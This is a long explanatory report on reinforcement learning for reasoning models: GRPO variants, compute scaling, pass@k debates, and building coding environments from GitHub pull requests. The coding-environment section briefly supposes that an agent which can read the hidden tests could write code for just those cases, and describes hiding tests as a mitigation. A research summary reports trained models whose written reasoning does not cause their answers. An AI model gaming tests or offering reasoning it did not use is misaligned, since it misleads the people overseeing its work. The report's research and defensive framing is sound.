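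Developers can also retire tasks during training. The recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) permanently drops a prompt once the policy's pass rate on it reaches 0.9, since prompts that have become easy tend to stay easy. At that rate, about four in five groups of 16 rollouts would still contain both passes and failures, so the rule gives up some usable signal to spend more rollouts on harder prompts. It improved the results in the paper's test.

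Training only on hard problems works poorly. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on problems it had failed in all 128 initial attempts, and it got much worse at easier ones. Using problems with a pass rate of 30–60% for half the training set prevented most of this decline, with little loss on the hard problems. Adding even easier problems did not help and sometimes made results worse.

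The other way to change p is supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. If fine-tuning raises the pass rate on a set of tasks from 1% to 10%, the share of useful groups of 16 rises from 15% to 81%. *CoScale-RL* (2026) labels every problem unsolvable at the start, then repeatedly collects more worked solutions for the unsolved ones and fine-tunes on them. A problem moves to reinforcement learning only when the model solves it often enough.

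### Length and difficulty biases

GRPO divides by the length of the rollout and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that both divisions distort what the model learns.

Dividing by length spreads a rollout's advantage over its tokens. If a failed rollout has an advantage of −0.58, each token receives −0.00058 when the rollout has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.000058 when it has 10,000. Training therefore penalizes each token less in long failures and rewards each token more in short successes. *RL in Name Only* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

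*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that the bias may explain part of the steady growth in R1-Zero's responses, which many readers took as a sign of deeper reasoning. This explanation requires DeepSeek's code to divide by response length, but the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups in which most attempts pass or most fail. It doubles the advantages when 4 of 8 attempts pass and triples them when only 1 does. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes this division and fixes the length normalisation. *What Broke & Why* recommends it when responses grow longer without becoming more accurate, or when the easiest prompts seem to dominate the updates.

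The extra weight GRPO gives lopsided groups may not be a defect. The size of a GRPO update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the size of a Dr. GRPO update is proportional to the square of that standard deviation, so GRPO moves relatively faster on very hard and very easy prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 prompts with realistic starting difficulties. GRPO raised the average solve rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 0.99 within 150 steps. But each simulated prompt had its own one-parameter policy, which ruled out the interference between prompts that can occur in a language model.

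Khatri and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters to compare dividing by the standard deviation of the group, dividing by that of the whole batch, and not dividing at all. The results were similar, so the choice seems to matter little for mathematics at that scale.

### DAPO and entropy collapse

*DAPO* began as an attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek had reached 47 on AIME 2024 by applying its R1-Zero method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. With plain GRPO on the same model, the DAPO team reached only 30. They then added their changes one at a time:

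| Training recipe | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore rollouts that hit the length limit | 36 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + add a graded penalty for excess length | 41 |
| + weight all tokens equally | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Two of the changes concern rollouts cut off at the length limit. By default, these count as failures, even if their reasoning was sound up to the cut. Ignoring them made training more stable. The graded penalty then discouraged excess length more gently, going from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at the limit of 20,480. Weighting all tokens equally means dividing the loss by the total number of tokens in the group instead of each rollout's own length, so long, repetitive failures no longer receive a smaller penalty per token.

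Raising the clipping limit was a response to entropy collapse. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. If the policy gives token j a probability p_j, the entropy at that point is −Σ p_j log p_j, which is zero when one token is certain. Reinforcement learning lowers entropy by favouring what has already worked. If entropy falls too fast, the rollouts in a group become nearly identical and tend to pass or fail together, which leaves no difference in reward to learn from.

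The DAPO team traced part of the problem to clipping. With ε = 0.2, one batch can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to at most 0.012. A token at 0.9 has a nominal limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Likely choices can therefore become near-certain while unlikely ones barely gain. The team raised the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28. They left the lower limit at 0.8 because lowering it could drive some tokens' probabilities to zero. They also dropped the drift penalty, reasoning that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point.

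Another common measure is to add an entropy bonus to the objective. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that on problems with an initial pass rate of 30–60%, using the bonus with a drift penalty prevented early collapse and gave the best results. On problems with a pass rate of at most about 6%, the same terms destabilised training, and removing both gave higher rewards.

The DAPO table lists the gain from adding each change to the earlier ones, so the individual gains might differ if the changes were added in another order. DAPO reached its final score in half as many updates as DeepSeek's run, but dynamic sampling generates extra rollouts for each update, so compute probably fell by less than half.

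### Whole-response ratios and capped weights

In GRPO, each token has its own ratio and its own clipping. Over a long response, these ratios can become erratic and make training unstable. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) therefore uses one ratio for the whole response, as *HISPO* (2026) explains. It is the geometric mean of the token ratios,

s_i = (ρ_{i,1} · ρ_{i,2} · … · ρ_{i,T})^(1/T),

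where T is the number of tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the plain product is about 21,000, while the geometric mean is 1.01. GSPO then clips the response as a unit.

According to *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), sharing one ratio obscures the contribution of individual tokens, and GSPO often needs tight clipping limits that slow learning. The loss of detail is limited, since GRPO already gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) questions whether the shared ratio matters. In its experiment, GSPO learned about equally well when the ratio was used only for clipping and not to weight the updates. The experiment used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. Stabilising such models was a main purpose of GSPO.

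CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, changes what happens at the limit. In GRPO, a token that passes the limit drops out of the update. CISPO gives each token the term

min(ρ_{i,t}, ρ_max) · A_i · log π_θ(y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,<t})

and treats the capped ratio as a constant weight. The token's influence stops growing at the cap, but the token still counts. This preserves the signal from improbable tokens, which are the ones that tend to reach the upper limit. The DAPO team found that such tokens had an average probability below 0.2.

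Khatri and colleagues found that GSPO and CISPO reached clearly higher pass rates than DAPO's objective, with CISPO slightly ahead late in training. When they later used DAPO's objective in their finished recipe, the pass rate rose more slowly but reached a similar level. CISPO was also less sensitive to the choice of limit.

They also tested computing the model's last layer at higher precision. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, which distorts the ratios even before any update, and higher precision was meant to fix this. With it, training approached a pass rate of 0.61 instead of 0.52, a larger gain than many changes to the algorithm gave. It made little difference for the same model in the finished recipe, which was more robust to such errors.

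### How results grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. Citing OpenAI, they also report that the amount of reinforcement learning increased more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Because long runs use so much compute, developers want to predict their results from short ones.

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a formula, mostly on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model. Pass rates on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

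R(C) = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the compute spent so far, R_0 the starting pass rate and R_max the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model reaches half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, doubling compute from C_mid takes the model from 50% to 80% of the possible gain, and doubling it again takes it to 94%. In the longest training run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The test problems came from the same dataset as the training problems, so this is evidence only that the curve predicts performance on similar problems.

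Some choices raise a run's performance ceiling, and others mainly affect how fast the run approaches it. Larger batches and longer responses slowed early progress but led to better final results, so a short trial can favour the wrong recipe. A larger model helped most, passing the smaller one's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute the smaller one used. Filtering out uninformative prompts raised the estimated ceiling in the initial tests, but removing individual components from the finished recipe mostly affected speed, so filtering is harder to classify.

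Results from 2026 cast doubt on how well anyone can estimate the ceiling. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human chess games and then on puzzles, rewarding them only if every move was correct. Most runs ended long before the pass rate levelled off, so they fitted a simpler law in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the pass rate. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports the same pattern for a commercial model's success on its training tasks, and steady gains on unseen ones.

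Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws directly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model, where the curves were almost indistinguishable, and then continued training to step 350. A run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler law, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off as the sigmoid predicts. Forecasts up to about twice the original compute were reliable for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning. The weaker coding forecasts matter for coding agents because Khatri and colleagues left agentic training to future work, and the later academic studies did not train on long software tasks either.

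In the chess experiments, models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. As total compute grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, also improved faster under reinforcement learning after longer pretraining.

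Training reward is a poor guide to progress. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, interrupted GRPO every 10 steps and kept only the strongest single direction of change in each weight matrix. The training reward was much lower than with ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on test problems was only slightly lower. Part of the usual rise in reward therefore comes from fitting the training problems more closely. However, models without the discarded changes generally did worse on tests of general knowledge and safety.

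A developer with a fixed compute budget also has to choose the group size, which is the number of attempts per problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues treat the total number of rollouts as the product of problems per batch, attempts per problem and number of updates. In experiments that used about 120,000 GPU-hours, the best group size rose with the budget and then levelled off. On the easier problems it reached 512, far above DeepSeek's 16, and the extra attempts made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. On hard problems the best group size was smaller, and the extra attempts mainly helped the model solve new problems.

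Khatri and colleagues, by contrast, saw almost no effect from group size. But they tried only 8 to 32 attempts per problem with a fixed total batch, and they expected clearer differences in larger batches. Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute the benefit of large groups to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. With more attempts per problem, progress was more even and fewer problems ended up unsolved.

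## What this training changed in reasoning models and whether it adds ability

Reasoning models scored far higher on mathematics and programming tests than the chat models before them, and researchers still disagree about why. Training on checked answers may have enabled the models to solve problems they could not solve before, or it may have made them reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

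### The first results

When OpenAI introduced o1, it reported that GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of problems on the 2024 AIME math exams with one attempt per problem, while o1 solved 74%. Taking o1's most common answer over 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. OpenAI also showed that o1's accuracy rose with more training and longer thinking, but it plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the compute.

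GPT-4o and o1 are separate products, and OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much of their earlier training they share. R1-Zero is a cleaner comparison because DeepSeek tested the same network throughout its training. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any worked solutions to imitate, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that taking the most common answer over several attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

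By late 2026, such tests were much too easy for the leading models. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised top tier of FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. When that tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

### Longer reasoning and self-checking

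DeepSeek gave R1-Zero a template that asked for reasoning first and then an answer, with no instructions on how to reason. The responses grew longer throughout training. Both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit late in training, so part of the final accuracy depended on the longer limit.

R1-Zero also increasingly checked its results, went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In an example that DeepSeek calls an "aha moment", the model stops partway through an algebra problem and starts re-examining its steps.

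These habits probably existed in some form before reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites studies that found backtracking and verification in base models, which are pretrained models that have not yet had reinforcement learning. One study it cites concludes that reasoning models mainly learn when to use such behaviour. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports cases in which a base model did nearly as well as its trained counterpart when the researchers chose the first two tokens of its answer. Two tokens can hardly teach a model mathematics, so the base model must already have had the skill in those cases.

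Training may do different things early and late. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that about 86% of the total amplification of a model's internal features happened in the first 50 steps, when the main change was in formatting. Reasoning improved more slowly. After the model seemed to have levelled off, another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

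### Counting success over many attempts

Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 2% of its attempts. A test with one attempt per problem will nearly always record a failure, even though the model can produce a correct solution. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

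pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 2%, pass@1 is 2% and pass@256 is about 99%. With p = 0.1%, pass@256 is 23%. In practice, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts. If training raises the success rate to 80% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, average pass@1 rises from 2% to 40%, while average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

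### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

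The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training step | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

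Between steps 150 and 450, the model's pass@1 on the test problems rose by 3.2 points, while its pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. Most of the improvement on new problems had come early, and further training mainly narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

Results on individual problems were similar. A base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved all but one of those. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit on what current RLVR can achieve. In their tests, however, distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k at every value of k.

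They acknowledge that better exploration, larger-scale training or repeated interaction with an environment might change the result. Their models answered in a single turn, so the study provides little evidence about agents.

### Sound reasoning and lucky answers

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with a thousand attempts may reach the right one through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 rarely solved school-level problems, and for five of the six AIME 2024 problems they could judge. The programming results also count against lucky guessing, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

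In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if its answer and chain of thought are both correct. A separate reasoning model with 8 billion parameters judged each chain several times, and the researchers confirmed some of its verdicts by hand. They compared the 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO's recipe to its base model. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025, up to K = 1,024. AIME 2025 is the better test because the exam took place after the base model's training data ended.

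Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the same chance for flawed reasoning, and p_c the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage of a sound attempt is

(1 − p_c)(α − β) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α exceeds β. With p_c = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, sound attempts average +1.18 and flawed ones −0.51. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, even though a flawed attempt that happens to reach the right answer still gets full credit. In the researchers' own training run, a substantial share of correct answers to easy problems still rested on flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

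The trained model showed little advantage on two easier benchmarks and none on Minerva. The judge required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so it may have rejected some of the base model's solutions for skipping steps. Still, the AIME 2025 gap is the best evidence that base models' success at large k overstates what they can solve by sound reasoning.

### Gains hidden by losses

An average can also hide gains on some problems and losses on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) retested, during training, problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, including problems from a benchmark outside the training data. As training continued, the model stopped being able to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gain. When the researchers restricted updates to the hardest problems,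 pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

The losses may occur because a model's probabilities must sum to 1, so reinforcing the correct solutions in a group of attempts can take probability away from correct solutions the group missed. If a method appears in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 misses it 85% of the time, while a group of 512 misses it 0.6% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that these losses occur mostly on problems the base model rarely solves, where training can settle on a wrong approach before sampling a right one.

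*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more attempts per problem would help a model that had stopped improving. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had plateaued after 3,000 training steps with 16 attempts per problem. When training continued with 512 attempts, its mathematics scores began rising again, whereas further training with 16 made them worse. The plateau therefore came from the training method, not a fixed limit in the model. But the study compared the final model with the stalled one, so it doesn't establish that the final model can solve problems the original base model never could.

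Other gains are on problems that the untrained model can already solve when given many attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school-level word problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

### A curriculum with a few taught solutions

If every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore gave models a little outside help on such problems. They started from five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ran three rounds of training, each with three stages:

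1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts it needs.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the student solves very rarely or not at all, and the student is fine-tuned on them.
3. The student trains with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems hard enough to stretch it but with enough successes to learn from.

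With the curriculum, pass@256 averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The difference was largest for a Llama model on MATH500, where pass@256 fell from 73.6 to 55.4 with ordinary RLVR and rose to 88.0 with the curriculum.

Across the five models, the researchers counted 538 cases in which the starting model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these. The true success rate on a problem failed 256 times could still be as high as 1.2%, by the paper's calculation at 95% confidence, so some would be solved on a second test without any training. But chance should move about as many problems from solved to unsolved as the reverse, and the totals imply that only 38 became unsolved.

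The study is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself. The teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, and the study reports no comparison with a model that received those solutions without reinforcement learning. Some pass@1 scores also differ between the paper's tables. One model's MATH500 score after training is 63.9 in one table and 46.1 in another.

The starting scores are also oddly low. One model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved no AIME 2024 problem on its first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts, even though Wen and colleagues had relied on it to judge AIME solutions. The test settings may have held it back, perhaps by cutting off long answers, and some of the measured gain could reflect adaptation to those settings. The safest conclusion is that teaching a model a few dozen solutions before reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems it can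 solve, which reinforcement learning alone usually did not do.

### What pretraining has to supply

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what most base models were pretrained on, so it is hard to say which abilities are new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models with 100 million parameters from scratch. They used artificial word problems whose difficulty depended on the number of arithmetic operations. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO on problems from different ranges and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

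On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. It raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not give the same benefit. This could explain why studies of standard mathematics benchmarks, which pretraining data covers heavily, find little new ability.

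Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining data used a second type of story, with the same arithmetic but different wording. Reinforcement learning could not transfer the skill to this type when it made up none or 0.1% of the data, but could when it made up 1%, even for problems with 20 operations.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found that learning to combine skills similarly depends on earlier training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model on chains of three to five algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. This helped substantially if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Otherwise, the model did not improve, although it could solve the individual parts. The paper notes that an earlier study found the opposite, so how much a model needs to see beforehand may depend on the task.

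A model can start solving problems it almost never solved before just by becoming more reliable at steps it already knows. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem needs 100 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves it about once in 38,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is below 1%. Raising the reliability of each step to 99% raises the success rate to 37%, without the model learning any new kind of step. The distinction between adding ability and improving reliability therefore matters less for long tasks than for short ones.

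### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with random rewards that did not depend on whether its answers were correct. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when training rewarded correct answers. Random rewards often did not improve models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

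*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three competing explanations. Shao and colleagues' explanation is clipping, which they show can make a model's already common behaviors more frequent, even when the rewards carry no information. The Qwen model often reasoned in program code without running it, and random rewards raised the share of such responses from 65% to over 90%.

The second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested models on newly made problems and found that only correct rewards gave consistent gains. A third explanation is that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that sufficiently strong models from other families improve too.

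*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the stage of pretraining matters. The researchers applied reinforcement learning, with either correct or random rewards, to checkpoints saved at different points in training. Early checkpoints barely improved with either kind of reward, and later ones improved only with correct rewards. Some checkpoints from mid-training, a later phase on more specialised data, reached high accuracy with both.

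The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. A higher score on an old benchmark may therefore reflect memorization or existing habits, and the gains don't show that correct rewards are pointless. Many experiments on both sides of the dispute use Qwen2.5 models, so results on newer problems and other model families are more informative.

### Open problems solved in 2026

AI systems now solve problems whose answers could not have been in their training data. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. An earlier result, found with Anthropic's model Fable, was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician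 Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

These results show that such systems can do more than repeat known solutions, but they do not settle the dispute over how a trained model compares with its own base model. Tao's remark concerns a blind search for counterexamples, and a pretrained language model does not search blindly. Finding out what reinforcement learning contributed would require giving the base model the same problem thousands of times, which outsiders cannot do because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the relevant models private.

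Pretraining has also improved over the same period. The evaluation organisation METR calculated from OpenAI's published figures that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026). Better base models, more reinforcement learning and more computation per problem could all have contributed, and the companies have not disclosed enough to separate their effects. The limits that researchers measured in 2025 on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters clearly do not apply to today's largest systems.

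### Right answers and the reasoning behind them

A model can write sound reasoning and still not use it to reach its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting the chain of thought short and forcing an early answer. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first k of T reasoning tokens. Their measure of causal importance is

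CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. A score near zero means the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason.

Another measure, sufficiency, is whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning. The researchers deleted the stated answer and gave the remaining text to a second model, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass it while leaving out steps.

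The study trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each of 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On a matrix-manipulation task, for example, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

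The researchers then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, it did about as well as the model trained to reason. Where either measure was high, the model trained to reason was 18 points more accurate. The written steps thus improved accuracy on some tasks and made little difference on others, and a reader could not tell which from a correct answer alone.

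The models were small, and many of the tasks were simple enough to solve without writing anything down, so the proportions may not carry over to large models on hard problems. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, fine-tuning on 64 worked explanations before reinforcement learning raised causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4 by the end of training. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning, even without worked explanations, and left accuracy about the same.

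## How a coding task becomes a training environment

Training on a mathematics problem requires only the problem and its answer. To train an agent on a software repair, developers also need a copy of the broken software, a machine that can run it, and tests that distinguish a working repair from a faulty one. They call this package an environment. Environments are hard to build in large numbers, and because the tests determine the reward, a mistake in them can teach the model the wrong thing.

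### The parts of an environment

Da, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-RLVR*, trained software agents in environments with a typical layout:

- The task statement describes a bug or a missing feature, often in the words of someone who reported it on GitHub, a website that hosts open-source projects.
- The repository snapshot contains the project's files as they stood before anyone fixed the problem.
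- The container, usually made with a program called Docker, serves as the sandbox and already has the right versions of the programming language and supporting libraries.
- The tools let the agent act. A command line and a file editor are often enough.
- The tests determine the reward. Some check the requested change, and others check that the rest of the project still works.

A training system needs a standard interface to the environment. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes one in which `reset()` starts a fresh attempt, and `step()` submits an action and returns the observation, the reward and whether the attempt is over. The article also warns that infrastructure failures can be mistaken for failed attempts. In one project, timeouts and unavailable scorers produced a reward of zero until the developer excluded those attempts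 from the group. With GRPO, a false zero also lowers the baseline for the other attempts in the group.

An agent that could read the tests could write code for just those cases, so builders usually add the new tests only after the agent has finished. *Scaling Agentic RL*, published in July 2026 by the AI infrastructure company Prime Intellect, points out that some public datasets leave the tests readable inside the container. Prime Intellect's own versions of these datasets remove the tests and restore them for scoring. The company calls this a mitigation because scoring still happens in the container where the agent worked, and it plans to move grading to a separate sandbox.

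### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the grading scheme that many later coding environments adopted. Its tasks come from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review and merge. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues chose pull requests that contained both a fix and tests, and ran the tests without the fix and then with it. A fail-to-pass test fails without the fix and passes with it, so it checks whether an agent has solved the problem. A pass-to-pass test passes both times and checks that the agent has not broken behaviour that the fix should leave alone.

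Write F for the fail-to-pass tests, P for the pass-to-pass tests, and pass(t) for the result of test t on the agent's version of the code, either 1 or 0. The reward is the product

V = ∏ pass(t), taken over every test t in F and P,

so one failure anywhere makes it zero. As *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) spells out, a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and an attempt with no valid patch all count as the same failure.

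Every SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and 40% have two or more. In the other 60%, only one test checks whether the agent solved the reported problem. Existing behaviour is usually better covered, with a median of 51 additional tests per task.

### One bug from report to reward

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. A user reported that its function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, with an error about a variable, `kern`, that the code used before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as an example of a well-made task. It becomes a reward in five steps:

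1. The builders take SymPy as it stood before the fix and install what it needs. The pull request that fixed the bug added a test that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. This test crashes on the old code and passes on the new, so it is a fail-to-pass test.
2. A rollout starts in a new container. The agent receives the user's report and the old code, but neither the fix nor the new test.
3. The agent might run the user's example to reproduce the crash, search for `kernS`, find the route through the function that skips the assignment, edit it and run the example again.
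4. The harness saves the agent's edits as a patch, a file listing the changed lines. The grader applies this patch and the developers' test changes to a clean snapshot and runs the tests. A log parser then extracts a result for each test from the printed output, as *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes.
5. If every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test has passed, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

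A patch that only suppressed the error would stop the crash but fail the new test, because `kernS` would not return the right formula. A patch that fixed this formula but broke another might fail a pass-to-pass test. Either failure would give the patch a score of zero. GRPO then uses the scores from a group of such attempts to update the model, as it does for mathematics problems.

### Tasks from past issues and pull requests

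A resolved issue with a merged pull request can supply a problem described by a user, a solution written by an expert, and tests. Few have all three in usable form. Jimenez and colleagues got 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 Python projects.

SWE-bench was built to evaluate models. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the same method to build tasks for training. They extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 projects but built environments for only 11, because old versions of a project need different libraries and the researchers configured these by hand. The 2,438 finished tasks took about 200 hours of human work and 6 terabytes of storage. Nearly a third of them came from the pandas library.

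*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) used an agent for installation, which tries a set-up, reads the errors and revises it. The researchers began with 29.5 million pull requests, of which 8.6 million included tests and about 806,000 also referred to an issue. Selecting suitable projects left about 584,000, but only 41,349 of these yielded a working environment with a fail-to-pass test. The researchers then used three language models to judge whether each issue was clear enough to act on, and ran the tests three times to remove tasks with unstable results. They kept 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages.

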